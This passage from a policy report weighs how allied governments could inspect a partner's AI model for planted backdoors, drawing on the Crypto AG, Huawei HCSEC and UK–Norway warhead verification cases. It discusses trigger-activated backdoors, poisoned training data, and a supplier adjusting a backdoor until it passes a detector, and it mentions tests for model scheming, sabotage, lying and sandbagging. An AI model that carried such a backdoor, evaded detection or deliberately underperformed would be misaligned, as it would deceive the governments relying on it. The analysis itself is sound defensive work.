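Guarding the machines is the most practical answer to physical attacks. Sakurai proposes that the organisation in charge of a machine sign a certificate for its chip's unique identity number. A user can then check that a report came from a machine at a known site, which should also make it harder to divert the connection. The check took about five milliseconds in tests, and the organisation can withdraw a certificate without waiting for the chip maker. Intel and AMD have similar schemes, but each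 company's scheme covers only its own processors, and AMD's is mainly for cloud providers.

Sakurai's scheme assumes that the organisation is honest, so the ally would learn nothing new from a certificate supplied by its partner. The two governments could instead guard a site together, with the ally's staff watching the installation and signing their own certificates. They could also record each chip's public attestation key, so they would notice if the maker certified a different one for the same chip. Sakurai ties the certificate to the chip's number because the keys change with every security update, but two governments could log the updates. This record would not expose a forgery if the maker had kept a copy of the chip's secret. A dedicated line from the guarded building would still help in that case, although the ally would be relying on its guards at least as much as on the chip.

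Opening some of the chips to look for tampering would give the ally much less. Gu and colleagues describe probing the inside of a modern GPU as difficult and likely to destroy it, so inspectors could examine only a sample, never the chips that stay in use. If one chip in ten had been altered, opening 22 at random would give about a 90% chance of including an altered one. If one in 1,000 had been altered, the chance would be about 2%. Inspectors should take their samples from the servers that handle the ally's requests, since a supplier would have no need to alter any others. Inspection would also fail to detect a maker that had kept copies of the secret keys, because the chips themselves would be unaltered.

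## Joint inspection between states

Two governments that guard a data centre together already carry out a simple kind of joint inspection. States have tried more ambitious kinds on other technology that its owner would not fully disclose. Swiss experts took apart a suspect cipher machine, British analysts spent years reading the source code of Chinese telecoms equipment, and Britain and Norway built an instrument that checks one property of a nuclear warhead without revealing its design.

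### Crypto AG and the suspect cipher machine

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to many governments, including allies of the United States and West Germany. American intelligence agencies had influenced it since the 1950s with its owner's consent, and in 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly took it over. The company sold strong machines to some customers and weak ones to others, whose messages the two agencies could read.

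In 1977, a former head of research at Crypto AG told the Swiss federal police that the firm belonged to German and American intelligence and built flaws into its machines on their orders, according to *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by GPDel, the parliamentary committee that oversees Switzerland's intelligence services. The army's signals office advised the police to get a suspect machine from abroad and analyse it, but obtaining one from a neighbouring country took until 1982. A year later, the office's experts could neither prove nor conclusively rule out tampering. They had found a mismatch between the machine's logic circuits and its user documentation, which could have been sabotage or a mistake.

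The police investigated again in 1994, after Iran had accused Hans Bühler, one of the firm's sales engineers, of spying and held him for nine months. They questioned him and 20 other people connected with the company. Only two could describe any alleged tampering. The police traced the firm's ownership as far as a Liechtenstein foundation that held West German money, but reported in May 1995 that they could not identify the real owners.

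Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known about Crypto AG's weakened ciphers since the autumn of 1993. It collected technical details so that it could break them too, and it did not tell the defence minister. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) recounts that five other European countries, including France and the Netherlands, also exchanged details of the ciphers. The public got solid evidence only in February 2020, when journalists reported on parts of a leaked CIA history of the operation.

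An insider and a leaked document therefore revealed much more than the inspection did. The case also suggests that an ally can't assume its own intelligence service will pass on what it knows. A service that discovers a backdoor in a widely used AI model may want to use it against other countries and so not tell the ministry buying the model.

GPDel accepts that Crypto never sold weak machines to the Swiss government, and gives some of the credit to officials who could inspect the machines and influence their design. In the committee's view, this works only if the supplier develops and builds its products in Switzerland. But another Swiss firm sold insecure machines to the federal administration, including the intelligence services, so buying from a domestic company was not enough. GPDel therefore also wants the government to employ its own cryptologists, and it considers the skill of checking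 ciphers inseparable from the skill of breaking them. Similarly, a ministry that wants to find backdoors in AI models will need people who know how to plant them.

A language model is harder to inspect than a cipher machine because nobody can write down what its weights ought to be, so an inspector has no description to compare them with. A cipher machine follows a definite procedure that experts can write down and analyse for weaknesses, and even so the Swiss experts could not reach a verdict. Unlike a weak cipher, which is weak for every message, a backdoored model may behave perfectly until it receives its trigger.

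### The Huawei centre and its source code

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement with the British government. Huawei owned the centre, but its roughly 40 staff needed the same security clearance as members of Britain's intelligence services. Huawei's headquarters approved the building to hold all of the company's source code. A board set up in 2014 oversaw the work. By its 2019 report, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) chaired the board, with a Huawei executive as deputy. The accountants Ernst & Young checked every year that headquarters wasn't interfering.

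In 2018 the centre completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British telecoms operators, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board (2019). The NCSC blamed poor engineering for the defects and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them. That judgement could not rule out a deliberate flaw that the centre had missed or that looked like carelessness.

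It was much harder to show that the code the analysts read was the code running in British networks. Programmers write source code, and a compiler turns it into the binary file that a machine runs. To check that they matched, the analysts had to compile the source themselves and get a file equivalent to the one in use. They first tried this in 2011 and failed, because the team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only part of the code. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and seems to have provided it since 2017.

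The analysts then found that Huawei's build process was too disorderly to repeat reliably. The computers used for compiling still held code from earlier builds, and some compilers could produce different results from the same source. By the 2019 report, the centre had a repeatable build for one broadband product, but no British operator could use that version. The board concluded that nobody could be confident that the reviewed source had produced the software in British networks.

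A year later, the HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) reported that the centre could match eight builds, although Huawei was still doing this as a special project for Britain instead of as part of its normal process. The analysts also had too many versions to check. Four British operators were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and the centre had no evidence that other countries used the same software, so it couldn't rely on anyone else's analysis. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* records further progress on matching builds but no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's products. By then the British government had decided to remove Huawei from its 5G networks by 2027.

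In these years the centre never gave Britain more than what its board called "limited assurance". This was still useful, because the British understood the equipment's defects well enough to tell Huawei what to repair in an emergency, which they had to do in 2019. That year the centre also delayed giving Huawei full details of a serious vulnerability until Britain had time to protect itself. An ally that finds a backdoor trigger in a partner's model may want the same right to delay disclosure.

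An AI model is easier to match than to read. Under arrangements A and B, the inspector examines the same kind of file that the ally runs, so matching the two files by hash takes minutes or hours instead of years. HCSEC's analysts could point to a line of source code and explain why it was dangerous, but nobody can do that with a weight. A model's closest equivalent to source code is its training data and training code, and its equivalent of a matching build is a training run that produces the same weights when repeated.

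Even a perfect match would not rule out a backdoor. The board warned in 2019 that linking source to binary "in no way confers an assurance on either engineering quality or security". Likewise, confirming that a model was trained on its declared data does not show that it is safe, because the data may be poisoned. An ally that receives training data should also test early whether they are complete, for example by repeating a short stretch of the training. Britain waited about six years after its first failed test for what appears to have been the full code.

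### The information barrier for warheads

If Britain dismantled nuclear warheads under a treaty, inspectors from other countries would want to confirm that the warheads were real. But letting them take unrestricted measurements would reveal secrets and break Britain's promise not to help others acquire nuclear weapons. Since 2007, Britain has worked on this problem with Norway, which has no nuclear weapons. They built an information barrier, a device that takes a sensitive measurement and reveals only the information both sides have agreed to share.

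Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) explains how the device works. Plutonium gives off gamma rays that depend on its mix of isotopes, which are slightly different forms of the element. A detector picks up the rays, and an electronic unit calculates the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240. The unit then compares the ratio with a threshold both sides agreed on and reports a pass or a fail. The inspectors learn whether the plutonium is weapons-grade but not its exact composition, which the owner may consider secret.

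Norway and the United Kingdom first tested prototypes of the device in the field in June 2009, at a mock dismantlement site in Norway. They swapped roles for the exercise, with Norway playing the nuclear power and Britain the inspector (Norway and the United Kingdom 2010). In 2012 they measured real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, then used the results to make the device more accurate. In 2014 they tested the improved method on standard samples. They stress that the device is still a research tool and would be difficult to use in a real inspection.

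Both sides have to trust the device, which is difficult because the owner worries that it might record secrets and the inspector worries that the owner might have rigged it to pass. Britain and Norway therefore designed it together from ordinary commercial parts. They also wrote its software in two programming languages to learn which version would be easier to check. Inspectors also face the initialisation problem, which is how to confirm that the object in front of them is what the owner claims.

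A 2010 exercise showed how little a visit may achieve. Norwegian inspectors visited a site at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, where their hosts, playing a cautious nuclear power, would not show them building plans or explain how the warhead containers were made. The inspectors left with incomplete information and could not tell whether the host could fake the measurement. Britain and Norway concluded that improvised visits are unlikely to be worth much, and that both sides should agree on detailed procedures well in advance. An ally given a one-day tour of a supplier's data centre would probably learn just as little.

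The barrier carries over well to AI, since a secure enclave can run a secret test on secret weights and release only the result. Finding something to measure is harder. Physics determines what an isotope ratio means, but researchers know of no quantity that is always high in a backdoored model and low in a clean one. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* makes a similar comparison with a Cold War treaty, under which inspectors used neutron readings to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one with an identical first stage. A model's weights give off no such signal, so a barrier for AI can only report an imperfect detector's result, and a supplier with a copy of the detector can keep adjusting its backdoor until the model passes.

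Britain and Norway also distinguish trust, a positive expectation about another state's motives, from confidence, a judgement based on evidence. Two states can trust each other a lot and still have little ability to notice if one changes its behaviour. Close allies are in roughly this position with AI models.

### What allied bodies test

Several allied bodies already test AI models together, but mostly for risks other than backdoors. In late 2024, the American and British government AI institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. They measured the models' skills in biology, hacking and software development, and also tested how well Claude's safeguards held up. An ally can use the results to judge how dangerous a model might be if misused, but not whether somebody has planted a backdoor in it.

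These tests also depend on the developer's cooperation. Anthropic skipped British pre-release testing for Mythos 5.1 in 2026, according to the *Financial Times*. The British institute has relevant expertise, since some of its researchers worked with Anthropic on the experiment with 250 poisoned documents, but that was research on test models, not an inspection of a model an ally had supplied.

Australia and Britain signed a memorandum in May 2026 that connects their AI institutes. Captain Compliance's *Australia and U.K. Deepen AI Cybersecurity Partnership as Frontier Model Risks Accelerate* lists the main areas of cooperation as sharing information about new capabilities, improving evaluation methods, conducting joint research and managing cybersecurity risks. The institutes could use such an agreement to develop backdoor tests together, but the list doesn't mention such tests, and the Five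 Country communiqué of August doesn't provide for them.

Military partners have gone further in sharing models. At a trial in England in April 2023, members of AUKUS, the defence partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, used AI on drones and ground vehicles to find and track military targets. They exchanged models and retrained some of them in flight. A partner normally needs the weights to run a model on its own drone, so this was probably close to arrangement B. However, the models were small and specialised, and the aim was to see how well they worked together.

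NATO set up a review board for data and AI in 2022, and the board began work on a certification standard the following year. The standard was meant to help members follow NATO's principles for responsible use, such as reliability and traceability. Traceability could help investigate a suspected backdoor, but certifying that a project follows good practice is different from searching its model for backdoors.

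Allies could also adapt older agreements. *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021) describes test agreements between the United States and eleven other countries, including Australia, Britain, Canada and Norway. A separate programme links the Five Eyes countries. These agreements let partners test equipment jointly or pay to use one another's facilities. The Pentagon can also send employees to work on a joint project in a partner's facility. Stanley-Lockman suggests using these arrangements for AI because countries could start sooner than if they had to fund and build a shared test centre.

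National frameworks mostly rely on documents. In *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, Powell and Oswald (2024) propose that supplier and customer jointly fill in a "system card" covering a system's supply chain, performance, security and legal compliance. Trained officials would then review the evidence, and contracts could require the supplier to disclose more. They define assurance to include showing that a system does "nothing it shouldn't do", which in principle covers backdoors. They also report concerns about poisoned data, but their framework would still need a working detection method.

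*Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025), by Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, comes closer to testing for secret loyalties. It recommends that US agencies check models for scheming, including sabotage, lying and deliberate underperformance, before deploying them. The agencies would set an acceptable failure rate in advance, then repeat the tests with data close to those in real use. The company is concerned about models that develop harmful aims by accident, but the same tests might expose a planted loyalty if the test scenario gives the model a reason to act on it.

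| Arrangement | Main purpose | Do partners get the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| US–UK institute tests, 2024 | Capabilities, misuse and safeguards | No, only access for testing |
| Australia–UK agreement, 2026 | Capabilities, cyber risks and evaluation methods | Not among the listed areas of cooperation |
| AUKUS trial, 2023 | Performance and working together | Probably, for small military models |
| NATO certification standard | Responsible use | Not its purpose |
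| Defence test agreements | Performance of equipment | They cover facilities and testing tools |
| Powell and Oswald's framework (proposal) | Documented evidence, including security | Depends on the contract |
| Apollo Research's guidelines (proposal) | Scheming | Not specified |

### Would a joint inspection centre be worth it?

Two allies could set up a permanent centre for inspecting AI models. The supplier's weights would stay on guarded machines there, and the ally's inspectors would have white-box access to run their own tests. The inspectors could keep improving their methods as new versions arrived, much as HCSEC's analysts improved their tools every year.

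A permanent centre could also deter a supplier from planting a backdoor by raising the risk of exposure. That risk seems to have mattered to Crypto AG's owners. According to DW's *US, Germany spied on countries via Swiss firm*, the German intelligence expert Erich Schmidt-Eenboom said Bühler's detention was one of the reasons the BND left the operation a year later.

The supplier's most likely objection is that inspectors would learn its secrets, but allies have found ways to share even more dangerous ones. American and British experts could study warhead verification in depth because a 1958 treaty lets the two countries exchange classified nuclear information (US Department of Energy, 2017). Norway had no such arrangement, so it needed the information barrier. Allies could use both approaches for AI, with a treaty for vetted inspectors and restricted outputs for whatever the treaty doesn't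 cover.

The secrets of a frontier model belong mainly to a company, however, so its government may not be able to share them. Huawei opened its source code to British-vetted staff because it wanted to keep selling equipment in Britain. A single ally may have much less influence over an American AI company whose products are in demand everywhere. Several allies that buy together, or a supplier government that makes inspection a condition of its own contracts, would have a better chance of getting access.

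Export rules could also stop an inspection that both sides want. When the United States put Huawei on its list of restricted companies in 2019, HCSEC was listed too because it was part of Huawei's British arm. The restrictions delayed some of the tools and equipment HCSEC needed for its evaluations. Washington then tightened the rules again, and in July 2020 the NCSC advised operators to stop buying certain Huawei products because it feared the changes would prevent it from giving enough assurance about them. In November 2020 Huawei moved HCSEC into a separate company that was not on the list.

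The problem would be more direct with an American model. The order of June 2026 would also have shut out an ally's inspectors, even in the United States. The two governments could agree in advance on a standing licence that names the inspectors, covers their tools and includes later versions of the model. This would deal with ordinary delays but would not fully protect the ally from a supplier government that wanted to end the inspections. A sudden withdrawal of the licence would at least be a warning.

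Even a centre that worked smoothly could do harm if officials took a clean report as proof that a model was safe. They might then give the model more sensitive work or stop monitoring its actions. To prevent this, the centre should report how much its inspection could have found. HCSEC's board lowered its level of assurance when the evidence got worse, and it published its reasons. An AI centre could also measure its own miss rate by hiding backdoored models among the ones it inspects, much as TrojAI did with its sealed tests. The inspectors should also be free to choose what they examine. HCSEC's board complained that a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's choice of products in 2020, and with a close ally, political pressure could limit the choice too.

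Asking to inspect an ally's model may look like an accusation. It would help if each country regularly opened some of its own models to the other. Britain and Norway did something similar when they swapped roles. A smaller ally with no frontier model could offer its specialised military models for inspection, or host exercises in which each side hides backdoors for the other to find.

The harder diplomatic problem is disclosing a backdoor once it has been found. When the Crypto story broke in 2020, the countries that had been spied on stayed particularly quiet, and Swissinfo points out that any comment would have been an admission of negligence. A government that had relied on a backdoored model for years might also prefer silence, and the ally that supplied it would not object. Other countries using the same model would remain exposed. The agreement that sets up a centre should therefore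 specify who must be told of a confirmed backdoor and how soon. HCSEC normally reported flaws to the government, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time, which made it harder for any one of them to conceal the findings.
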